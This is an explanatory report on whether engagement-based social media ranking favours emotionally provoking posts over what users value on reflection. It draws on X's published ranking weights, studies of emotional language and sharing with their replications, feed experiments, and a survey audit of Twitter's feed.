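# Immediate engagement, emotional response and considered preference: what the evidence shows

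## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

Recommender systems choose and order what people see on social media, video sites and news apps. Most of them record what a person clicks, watches or replies to, use this to predict how that person will respond to other items, and put the items they predict will get the most engagement near the top. Critics argue that this favours posts that provoke an emotional response over posts that people would call worth their time.

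Suppose a user of X (formerly Twitter) sees a post that insults people like her and writes an angry reply. The platform logs the reply, which usually counts in the post's favour. An hour later, a researcher shows her the same post and asks whether she wants to see more like it, and she says no. Both records are accurate, but they would produce different feeds. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) gives the angry reply as one of several reasons not to treat engaging with an item as the same as valuing it. People also click on things just to find out more about them, and watch videos out of temptation.

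### The terms

Engagement means recorded behaviour towards content, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, reposts and replies. Anyone who takes the woman's reply as a sign that she wants such posts is inferring a revealed preference, which assumes that people choose what they want. Her answer to the researcher is a stated preference. The critics care about a third quantity, her reflective valuation, which is the worth she would assign to the post after deliberation. Nobody observes that directly. Milli, Belli and Hardt treat value the way social scientists treat quality of life or political ideology, as something hidden that has to be inferred from data. A survey answer is evidence of it, and a like is weaker evidence. Any study that reports a gap between engagement and value has therefore compared engagement with an estimate of value, and part of the gap may come from the estimate.

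The immediate emotional reaction to a post, or affective response, has two dimensions. Arousal is how strongly the emotion activates a person, from calm to agitated, and valence is whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Anger and delight are both high in arousal, but anger is unpleasant and delight is pleasant. Sadness is unpleasant but often low in arousal. If arousal makes people reply, angry and joyful posts should both get many replies, whereas if unpleasantness does, angry and sad posts should.

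Researchers often measure emotional response by asking about named emotions. In an audit of Twitter's feed, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked readers how much happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety the author of a tweet expressed, and how much of each they felt themselves. The two can differ, since an angry post may amuse the person reading it. The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the emotions the author expressed. Readers' own politics can lead them to misjudge an author, while GPT-4 was given only the text, without images or linked pages. The two sets of labels led to qualitatively similar results, which offers some reassurance because their weaknesses differ.

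Much of the literature describes the gap between immediate reactions and considered preferences using two labels from psychology, System 1 for fast, automatic responses and System 2 for slow, deliberate judgement. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues, without presenting new data, that feeds learn mostly from System 1 because quick reactions are more frequent and more uniform across people, which makes them easier to predict. The labels are a simplification. Someone who spends four minutes composing a furious reply is deliberating, at least about the wording. Someone who rates twenty posts in a row for a researcher may be answering on reflex. It is safer to treat speed and reflection as matters of degree than to assign every click to System 1 and every survey answer to System 2.

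### How engagement-based ranking works

Engagement-based ranking orders content by the predicted chance that a user will act on it. For each candidate post, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions. The platform has set a weight for every action, and the score is the weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid u,p)$$

Here *u* is the user, *p* the post, *a* runs over the actions, and *w*ₐ is the weight of action *a*. Twitter's April 2023 version used ten kinds of engagement. According to Social Media Today, the weights Twitter published that year included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with.

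Suppose two posts are scored only on likes, with a weight of 0.5, and replies, with a weight of 13.5. The user has a 10% chance of liking Post A and a 0.1% chance of replying to it, so its score is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 13.5 = 0.0635. The user has a 2% chance of liking Post B and a 1% chance of replying to it, so its score is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.145. Post B ranks higher, with more than twice the score, although the user is five times as likely to like Post A. About 93% of Post B's score comes from the predicted reply, and it would be the same whether that reply was grateful or furious.

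Twitter's weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply do not show that it considered a reply 27 times as valuable. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code that X released in August 2026, reports that the weights also allow for how common each action is, because a rare action needs a large multiplier before its small probability can affect the score much. If people liked posts 27 times as often as they replied, the two actions would have equal influence on average. A post unusually likely to draw a reply would still gain, and that is the kind of post at issue here. The weights also multiply predictions about one viewer, so a thousand angry replies from other people do not add to the score directly, but they do affect it through what the model learns from them.

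As Milli, Belli and Hardt point out, a weighted sum also cannot capture what a combination of behaviours implies, because it adds a separate term for each one. A reply with a like suggests approval, a reply without one is ambiguous, and a reply followed by a tap on "See less often" is close to a complaint.

Some terms in the formula are negative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that the 2023 formula put a high weight on the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", and described this as a welcome way for users to correct their feeds. The woman in the example would have sent a clearer message with that button than with her reply, but she would have had to think of using it.

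### What the platforms have disclosed

X has only partly disclosed its formula. The code released in 2023 lacked key parameters, model weights and the data, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Outsiders learned the value of each action from an explanatory file. In the file's first version, a reply was worth 27 retweets; Twitter then replaced those numbers with the set used above, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. X published new code in January 2026 but withheld the weights, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026).

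According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the August 2026 release restored the parameters that weigh different signals and was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. X did not release the systems that use Grok, its AI model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. On JOPR's reading, the ranking model now makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, while the weight of a reply has dropped to 5. Each second of predicted viewing time adds 0.004. If the published coefficients apply to raw seconds, 12.5 seconds would contribute as much as a 10% chance of a like. The system then adjusts the total. For example, it multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it.

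To reduce ragebait (posts made to provoke anger), X adds 15 to the reply weight, for a total of 20, when an original post comes from someone the user follows and who follows them back. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained the change in a post on 18 August 2026, which Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduced. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies were bringing users more of it. Bier called the change a "15x boost" for friends' posts, but in the code as JOPR describes it, the increase is fourfold. He also said the change cut ragebait sharply, but this is the company's own claim, and outsiders can't check it from the published code.

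X has kept adjusting the numbers. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an account by a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, put the weight of a like at 0.708 in early December 2026. "Not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. X had also built labels for posts that fish for replies, and a labelled post would lose its reply points altogether, though Mick could not confirm that this was live. These are one reader's findings, and Mick does not give the ordinary reply weight. If it was still 5, Posts A and B change places:

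| Weights | Like | Reply | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.064 | 0.145 |
| X, August 2026, ordinary post | 0.5 | 5 | 0.055 | 0.060 |
| X, August 2026, original post by a mutual follow | 0.5 | 20 | 0.070 | 0.210 |
| X, December 2026, ordinary post, reply weight assumed unchanged | 0.708 | 5 | 0.076 | 0.064 |

Post B ranks higher whenever a reply weighs more than about 8.9 times as much as a like. The negative terms can matter even more. At the December weights, a predicted 0.1% chance of "not interested" would lower Post B's score by 0.056, which is most of its total. "Engagement-based ranking" can therefore refer to many different formulas, and a finding about Twitter in early 2023 may not hold for X at the end of 2026.

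Even a complete list of weights does not show how the predictions are made. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* explains that, in the Grok-based version, what the model has learned about which posts draw attention is stored in the trained model, so readers cannot see it in the code.

This report has less evidence on other platforms. Milli, Carroll and colleagues cite press reports from December 2021 that TikTok predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Instagram has moved towards asking users what they want to see. Vicente recounts in *Why do our algorithms want to talk to us?* that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, presented a test feature in October 2025 that lets users tune the topics in their feed. Vicente suspected that a well-tuned feed might hold people longer, which would make it hard to tell whether the feature serves considered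 preference or engagement.

### Ways of estimating reflective valuation

The most direct measure is a survey about individual posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets each would have seen in the personalised feed, plus the ten most recent from accounts they followed. They showed each person the two sets mixed in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. An advantage of this method is that people state their preferences about the same posts the algorithm picked. But the browser extension hid the feed while it collected the tweets, so people judged them in a questionnaire rather than in their feed. Ratings of single posts also reveal little about the mix people want, since a person may be glad to see one gloomy news story but sorry to see ten. People may also not want to see a post that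 is worth seeing, such as bad news they ought to know. How far their answers can be trusted is a separate problem.

With value questionnaires, researchers ask people which broad values matter to them, then check how well posts express those values. A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reported in 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026), treats X's ranking as a problem of misaligned values in this broad sense. A person's broad values are probably more stable than their opinion of one tweet. However, this method requires a person or a model to label the values each post expresses, and people may profess values that they would not want to see in their feeds all evening.

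Researchers measure later regret by asking people, at the end of a session or the next day, what they wish they had skipped. By then the immediate emotion has faded, but so has much of the memory, and people may have forgotten a short video that annoyed them for eight seconds. Regret also confuses the quality of the content with the time spent on it, because a person can regret spending an hour watching clips even if every clip was good.

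Some people act on their second thoughts by setting limits on themselves, such as capping their daily time on an app, muting an account or tapping "See less often". These limits take some effort or sacrifice, so they are harder to dismiss than stated preferences. Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed that a user who taps "See less often" on a tweet almost certainly does not value it, and used that assumption to estimate how much evidence of value other actions carry. Their model ranked a retweet above a reply and a reply above a click. However, many people never use such controls, either because they are content or perhaps just because the button is two menus away. Time caps show that a person wants to use an app less, but not which content they want less of.

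Return visits can be measured without asking users anything. Milli, Carroll and colleagues describe work by Agarwal and others on a "System 2 recommender", which models when users come back to the platform, on the idea that a feed that serves their deeper preferences will bring them back. But people also return out of habit, because they got a notification, or because their friends are nowhere else. A return reflects the whole service, so it is hard to attribute to any one post. Return visits are also still behaviour, so using them replaces one revealed preference with another that takes longer to observe.

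These instruments fail in different ways, so a result that appears in both a survey and the limits people set is stronger evidence than the same result from two surveys.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The criticism of engagement-based feeds usually arrives as a single thought, but it contains three claims, and each could be true without the others.

The first claim is that emotion raises engagement. Testing this means separating the effect of a post's emotion from the effect of whom people choose to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues point out that emotional posts may get more likes because people chose to follow emotional accounts. Auditors deal with this by comparing the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Even then, the same researchers say, users may prefer the more emotional posts from the accounts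 they follow but have no way to ask for them, in which case the algorithm is giving them what they would have picked.

The second claim is that engagement departs from considered preference. Testing it requires data on behaviour (or a ranking based on behaviour) and some estimate of how much people value the same posts. The claim does not concern feelings. A headline that withholds the one fact the reader wants can get a click and a low rating while provoking little emotion.

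The third claim, that emotion explains why engagement departs from considered preference, does not follow from the other two. Emotional posts might draw more replies and also be valued more, while the clicks that disappoint people come from habit and from posts that withhold facts. Testing the claim requires measuring, for the same posts, how emotional they are, what people did, and what people thought of them afterwards. The key comparison is between posts that people rate equally. If the more emotional ones still draw more engagement, a ranking based on engagement will place them above the calmer ones.

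## Does emotional content get more engagement?

Emotional content usually gets more engagement, but how much more depends on the emotion, the kind of engagement and the study's method. In most studies, researchers collected posts or articles that people had already seen, scored them for emotion, and compared the scores with the number of shares. In a smaller number, they changed the content themselves and recorded what people did.

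### What people share

Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, tracked 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page in the autumn of 2008, a fifth of which reached the paper's most-emailed list. Human raters scored a random sample of 2,566 of the articles for how much anger, anxiety, awe and sadness they evoked. An article that scored one standard deviation (the typical spread between articles) above average on anger was 34% more likely to make the list. The increase was 30% for awe and 21% for anxiety, while sadness lowered the chance by 16%. These figures allow for where and how long each article appeared on the home page.

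Practical usefulness and awe each raised the chance by 30%, and interest raised it by 25%. So readers shared useful articles as well as ones that made them angry, and usefulness is closer to what people mean by worth. Most of this sharing was also private. When the researchers asked 343 readers whom they had last shared an article with, 82% named a friend or relative.

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used existing lists of moral words and emotional words to identify "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which appear on both. Each such word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets. The association was weaker for words that were emotional but not moral, at 15% for same-sex marriage, 8% for climate change and none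 for gun control. On gun control and climate change, tweets with moral-emotional words spread further among people on the author's own political side than among opponents.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) also examined the names and labels of political opponents, using 2.7 million posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. The table shows the change in shares or retweets associated with each extra word. Each range covers liberal and conservative accounts on both Facebook and Twitter.

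| Kind of word | News outlets | Members of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to political opponents | +29% to +57% | +58% to +180% |
| Refers to the author's own side | 0% to +37% | −25% to +20% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% to +17% | +5% to +10% |
| Negative | −2% to +8% | +12% to +45% |
| Positive | −11% to −2% | −5% to +4% |

Averaged over all eight data sets, each reference to an opponent was associated with 67% higher odds of a post being shared. The title attributes this to out-group animosity (hostility towards the opposing side), but the researchers counted mentions, which need not be hostile. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet announced that President Trump had been impeached, news that many people would share whatever its tone. But the reactions do suggest a good deal of hostility. On liberal outlets' Facebook pages, each reference to an opponent was associated with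 3.3 times as many "angry" reactions and 2.9 times as many "haha" reactions.

In *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025), Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to identify hostility and solidarity in 62,118 Facebook posts that US partisan accounts published in July 2024. In the first week, hostility was the better predictor of engagement. Hostile posts got 43% more engagement than other posts on conservative accounts and 46% more on liberal ones. In the week after a gunman shot Donald Trump, conservative posts that expressed solidarity with their own side had a larger gain in engagement (53%) than hostile ones (20%). After Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, solidarity posts also had a larger gain than hostile ones on liberal accounts (91% versus 79%).

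### Whether the word counts hold up

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the 20% figure from 2017 using the original data, then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them, by 15% per word for tweets about COVID-19 and 28% for tweets about the Mueller investigation. Adding the controls that Brady and colleagues had used eliminated the COVID-19 effect. In the other four collections, which lacked the data for those controls, the words predicted no change or less sharing.

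Burton and colleagues then ran a deliberately absurd test, counting the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. A higher count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five of the six it predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did. Length may partly explain this, since a longer tweet tends to contain more of every letter and every kind of word. They argued that researchers with this many tweets, and a free choice of which controls to add and which outliers to drop, can find a correlation for almost anything.

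Researchers can give up that freedom by registering their analysis in advance. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered replication with 849,266 messages, which found 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word. The paper also pools 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million messages. One version of its abstract gives a pooled effect of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). The version in FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in a database of replications, gives 13% (6% to 20%).

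The association therefore looks real, at a little under two thirds of its original size. This is an average, so a particular collection of tweets may still show no association, as Burton and colleagues found. If something other than the words explains the sharing in most of the 27 studies, pooling them does not remove that bias. Brady and Van Bavel worked on both the meta-analysis and the 2017 paper.

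Some newer work finds much larger effects, but it is too early to rely on them. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) re-examined the nine data sets from the 2017 and 2021 papers, using a language model instead of word lists to identify moral content. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of the nine, and in five of those it was associated with at least 2.4 times as many. The researchers describe this as work in progress, and they measured moral content in general, controlling for emotion. The language model was also only slightly more accurate than the word lists at recognising moral tweets (72% against 68% to 70%), so better measurement alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The comparison with the word lists may also be flawed, because the word-list figures for COVID-19 and the Mueller investigation match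 Burton's results for moral-emotional words, while those for the three topics from 2017 match Brady's results for moral words that were not emotional.

The effect of emotional language also varies with the issue. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) found that moral-emotional language spread widely on Chinese social media when users framed an issue in terms of individuals, but the effect weakened or reversed when the issue was how institutions govern. Ordinary users gained more from emotional language than verified and institutional accounts did.

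### What happens when researchers change the content

Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed tests in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story, so neither the visitors' tastes nor the importance of the story can explain a difference in clicks. According to *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a review of the economics of news by Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, so a headline that would have drawn 1,000 clicks would draw about 1,023.

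That is much smaller than the 12% or 13% for moral-emotional words and shares. Emotion may affect sharing more than clicking, or the correlational studies may overstate the effect. We can't tell which by comparing different words on different sites. Capozza and colleagues also describe a more recent experiment by Hopkins, Lelkes and Wolken (2025), in which headlines that mentioned a racial or ethnic identity drew more clicks. Like the Twitter results, this suggests that references to groups attract engagement in their own right.

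Experiments on sharing mostly measure what people say they would do. Berger and Milkman gave 45 people one of two versions of a true story about an airline that damaged a band's guitars. In the angrier version, the baggage handlers seemed not to care and the airline refused to pay. Readers of that version rated their likelihood of sharing the story at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, against 3.4 for the milder version. A pretest had found the two versions equally interesting, but the refusal to pay also gave readers a better reason to warn other customers. In *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, Brady and Van Bavel (2025) report experimental evidence that moral-emotional language affects people's intentions to share.

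Few experiments have altered whole feeds. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, recruited people to install a browser extension that could hide toxic posts on Facebook, X and YouTube as they loaded. Several measures of engagement fell, including time on Facebook, which dropped by about 10%. Users made up for part of that loss on other sites. This is the best evidence here that hostile content keeps people on a platform, since it comes from real use over time. However, toxicity is narrower than emotion, because a delighted post is emotional but not toxic. Hiding a post also removes its topic and the discussion beneath it, so losing those may explain some of the drop in time.

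Beknazar-Yuzbashev also ran a survey experiment to test whether people were better off with the toxic posts. He varied the posts' toxicity, recorded whether participants clicked to reveal them, and asked how much money they would want for transcribing 100 of them. If people demand more to transcribe toxic posts, that suggests they find them unpleasant, even if they are curious enough to click. He concludes from the two experiments that toxicity can raise engagement while lowering welfare, though he calls the welfare results mixed. The transcription fee is also only a rough measure of how people value the posts, because it partly reflects the tedium of the job.

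In a much larger experiment in India, Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked content of 8 million social media users with random content, according to Capozza and colleagues. Use of the platform fell by 35% and exposure to toxic content by 27%, mainly because the users most interested in toxic content spent less time there. This result is harder to interpret because random selection also removes other benefits of ranking, such as matching people to topics they care about. The 35% drop therefore cannot be attributed to emotion. The result still suggests that users vary a lot in how much they want toxic posts, and an average drop like the 10% on Facebook could hide the same variation.

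The most direct attempt to change only the emotional tone of a feed did not produce the expected result. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) used an image-generating model to make Instagram photographs calmer and more neutral, for instance by adding clothing, changing facial expressions and making people look older. In a first test, 56 people rated the edited pictures as less arousing than the originals, with no significant loss of quality. The researchers then gave 182 other people a feed of original, edited or greyscale images. Participants could switch to a second feed after 30 seconds, and the researchers measured how long they stayed in the first, up to five minutes.

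In the preregistered test, time spent on the feed did not differ between the groups. A later exploratory analysis covered only the 171 people who left before the five-minute limit. In this subset, people with edited images left sooner than people with the originals, by 0.44 SD. But six people in the edited group had stayed for the full five minutes, against one in the original group. Excluding everyone who stayed therefore removes more long visits from the edited group, which lowers its average even if the editing had no effect on anyone. The greyscale group also left sooner, by 0.38 SD, although people rated the greyscale feed less arousing than the edited one. If lower arousal made people leave, the greyscale group should have left sooner than the edited group.

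Participants who saw the edited feed did not report feeling any different from those who saw the originals. Since the editing did not measurably change their emotions, the experiment cannot show whether emotion keeps people scrolling. The researchers draw the same conclusion and note that they asked about feelings only once, after the feed ended.

### Arousal, negativity or something else

Sad content is shared less, which fits the idea that arousal drives engagement, since sadness is a low-arousal emotion. Sadness lowered an article's chance of making the most-emailed list in 2008, and in the tweets that Brady and colleagues studied in 2017, it was associated with 27% fewer retweets on average. It was the only emotion they tested whose effect had the same direction on all three topics. In the Chinese data from 2025, fear, a high-arousal emotion, drove sharing in debates where people disagreed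 about whether to blame individuals or institutions.

Anger is a less reliable predictor of engagement. It went with more retweets for tweets about climate change but fewer for tweets about same-sex marriage. Whether positive or negative words went with more retweets also depended on the topic. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word went with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. In tweets about climate change, negative words went with 31% more retweets and positive words made no clear difference. The conversation about same-sex marriage was mostly celebratory at the time, with hashtags such as #lovewins, while the one about climate change was mostly about harm.

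Neither arousal nor negativity predicts that reversal. A simpler account is that people share what fits the mood of their own side, which would also explain why solidarity overtook hostility in July 2024. Brady and Van Bavel found that when people share moral-emotional messages, members of their own party see them as more committed, while the other side sees them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. Someone who wants to seem loyal therefore has a reason to share posts that match their party's mood, whether angry or proud.

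Direct evidence for arousal is limited, because the large studies scored the text, not how activated readers felt. Berger and Milkman measured readers' activation in their guitar experiment and in a similar one about a funny advertisement. In both, the more emotional version made people feel more activated, which statistically accounted for part of their greater willingness to share. But each experiment had fewer than 50 participants, and the results barely reached statistical significance.

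Loyalty can explain sharing better than clicking, since other users do not normally see what a person clicks on. The Upworthy tests, which isolated the effect of negative words, suggest that negativity increases clicks. The results for shares have varied. *New York Times* readers in 2008 preferred to email positive articles, but in the 2021 data, news outlets' posts with positive words mostly got fewer shares on Facebook and Twitter. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) also found an advantage for negative articles. People may prefer to send cheerful articles to friends and share alarming ones publicly, but this is a guess, because the studies also differ in period and in how political the content was.

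Evidence on replies is the scarcest. Rathje and colleagues found that references to opponents strongly predicted comments on Facebook, but none of these experiments isolated the effect of emotion on replies. This gap is serious because Twitter's 2023 formula weighted replies heavily. The only evidence on viewing time is the drop in Facebook use when toxic posts disappeared and the null result with edited images.

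### People choose whom they follow

All the correlational results on social media are open to the confound mentioned earlier, that emotional posts may do well because people chose to follow emotional accounts. A researcher who pools posts from angry and calm accounts may find that angry posts get more shares, but can't tell whether anger makes people share or whether people who share a lot tend to follow angry accounts. Burton and colleagues raise a related problem. Similar people connect with each other, so a message can seem to spread because of its wording when it is passing between people who already agree.

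Brady and Rathje controlled for the number of followers, but this helps only a little. It adjusts for how many people could have seen a post, but not for what those people like or how many of them the platform showed it to. Marks and colleagues also controlled for how much engagement each account usually gets. This adjusts for accounts that are popular whatever they post, but a hostile post may still do well only because the account has attracted an audience that enjoys hostility.

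The headline tests avoid the problem because they showed visitors to the same site different headlines at random. The experiment that hid toxic posts at random avoids it too. But Upworthy's visitors chose to visit the site, and the people who installed the browser extension volunteered, so these effects are causal for those groups and may differ in others.

Auditors allow for people's choice of accounts by comparing the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one, but the ranking can influence whom people follow. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), who paid X users to switch between the two feeds. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after switching it off. Those users' reverse-chronological feeds therefore include accounts they followed because of the ranking, and auditors who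 use such feeds as the baseline will attribute those follows to the users' own choices.

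## Do people value, on reflection, what they engage with?

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked a group of Twitter users whether they wanted to see the kinds of tweets that the algorithm had picked for them. The users said yes to 65% of the tweets and no to 13%, and were indifferent to the rest. For political tweets, they said yes to 56% and no to 22%. The audit, whose final version appeared in March 2025, is the most careful comparison so far between an engagement-based feed and what its users say they want. The answers do not support the idea that such feeds consist mainly of posts people would rather not see, but they do suggest that the algorithm is worse at picking political tweets that users want.

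### Twitter's ranking against the newest posts

The 806 participants could take part once in each of four periods. More than half came back at least once, so the researchers collected 1,730 pairs of feeds. Each pair contained ten tweets from the ranked feed and ten from the reverse-chronological one, with about two appearing in both. Participants saw the tweets in random order and were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, answering "Yes", "No" or "Indifferent".

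The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD. The SD here measures how much participants differed in the average anger of their reverse-chronological tweets, so the increase is large compared with the differences between people's feeds. Still, participants saw at least slight anger in only 26% of ranked tweets, against 18% of reverse-chronological ones. Among political tweets, the figures were 62% and 52%. The ranked tweets also expressed more sadness (0.22 SD) and anxiety (0.23 SD), but no more happiness.

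Participants saw hostility towards the author's political opponents in 44% of ranked political tweets and 37% of reverse-chronological ones, an increase of 0.24 SD. The ranked tweets also made participants feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

Readers' own emotions changed less than the emotions they saw in the tweets. With the ranked feed, they felt slightly happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier (0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back, and people might come back to a feed that cheers them up.

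Despite the extra anger, participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the reverse-chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. They said yes to 64.8% of the ranked tweets and 62.6% of the reverse-chronological ones, and no to the same share of each. Among political tweets, however, they wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18 SD. They said yes to 55.7% of the ranked political tweets and no to 22.0%, compared with 59.8% and 16.2% for the reverse-chronological ones.

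Overall, participants did not prefer the newest tweets to those ranked by engagement, which is evidence against the claim that such ranking generally replaces posts people want with posts that merely provoke them. The two feeds contained similar numbers of political tweets, so the ranking must have done better on other tweets, which could include sport, jokes and hobbies. Even among the political tweets, most were ones that people said they wanted.

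On the other hand, a gain of two percentage points, or about one extra wanted tweet in every 45, is small for a system that predicts each user's behaviour in such detail. The reverse-chronological feed was also a weak baseline, because it favours whoever posts most often. The accounts that appeared most in this one were Reuters and the *New York Times*. According to Twitter's internal experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So the ranking clearly increased use, but it hardly changed the share of tweets that people wanted to see.

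It is harder to say why participants wanted the ranked political tweets less. Anger in the tweets is one plausible reason, but the ranking also changed whose tweets people saw. The share of political tweets that leaned right doubled from 8% to 16% for left-leaning participants, while the share that leaned left stayed at 21% for right-leaning participants. Since 77% of the sample leaned left, some of the dissatisfaction may have come from seeing more tweets from the other side, even when those tweets weren't angry.

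### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for "No", then took the ten highest-scoring tweets of the roughly twenty each user had rated, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they subtracted half a point from any tweet that was hostile to its author's political opponents. This ranked hostile tweets below others that the user wanted equally, but still above any that the user wanted less. The table shows how each feed differed from the reverse-chronological one, in SDs.

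| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets last among equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger authors expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger readers felt | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness readers felt | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |

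The bottom row overstates what any platform could achieve, because the researchers chose the tweets using the same answers they then used to score the feed. A platform would have to predict those answers for tweets the user had never rated.

The feed built from stated preferences was much less angry than Twitter's, which suggests that Twitter's ranking adds more anger than people ask for. It was still slightly angrier than the reverse-chronological feed, but this doesn't show that people wanted angry tweets, because about half of the available tweets came from Twitter's ranking. Ten tweets drawn at random from the same pool would have been angrier than the reverse-chronological feed by about 0.24 SD, and selecting tweets by participants' answers cut that gap by more than half.

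The tweets people said they wanted still stirred emotion. Tweets in the stated-preference feed made readers feel happier than the newest tweets did, by 0.44 SD, which was the largest emotional difference between the two. Whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant seems to separate wanted tweets from unwanted ones better than whether a tweet stirs emotion at all. The link may look stronger than it is because participants reported their feelings and preferences in the same sitting, and someone who has just said a tweet made her happy may be more inclined to say she wants more like it.

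The fall in hostility shown in the table is less encouraging than it looks. The stated-preference feed was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both feeds, making up 33% of political tweets in the stated-preference feed and 34% in Twitter's ranking. The two feeds also didn't differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

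These participants rejected hostility towards themselves but accepted it towards others, whereas critics often assume that people would reject hostility if they stopped to think. Milli and colleagues contrast this finding with work on Facebook by Agan and others, who found that ranking by engagement showed people more content from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them less. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference, whereas favouring one's own race or religion may be more automatic. The two studies also differ in platform and method, so this is only a possible explanation.

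The second version of the feed halved the share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents, to 17%, without lowering the stated-preference score. This was possible because users had only three answers to choose from, so many tweets tied. If someone says yes to fifteen tweets and the feed has room for ten, you can't tell from her answers which five she would miss least. The researchers broke these ties by keeping the less hostile tweets. A finer scale might have shown that users preferred some of the tweets that were dropped, so this result doesn't prove that users lose nothing when hostile tweets are removed.

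### How far the audit can be trusted

The audit measured Twitter's ranking and people's opinions, but not what the participants clicked, liked or replied to. It therefore compares one engagement-based ranking with stated preferences, and that ranking may also reflect other decisions by the company. Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, about 8% of the total, and 151 times in the reverse-chronological ones. No other account gained even an eighth as many appearances. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the difference between the feeds came from the decision to boost his tweets.

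The sample was also unusual. Participants came from a site that pays people to complete online tasks, and they had to install a browser extension. They were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33% in the survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%). They rated tweets for about half an hour, so some were probably tired by the end. Milli and colleagues excluded anyone who failed their attention checks, and got similar results when they counted only the first five to nine tweets in each feed instead of ten.

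Finally, each pair of feeds came from a single moment. If people write angrier tweets because the ranking rewards them, the reverse-chronological feed gets angrier too, and the audit will underestimate the ranking's effect. The changes in how people felt about the other side may also fade. Milli and colleagues point to a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking did not significantly change users' feelings about the parties over up to three months.

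### Values, likes and replies on X

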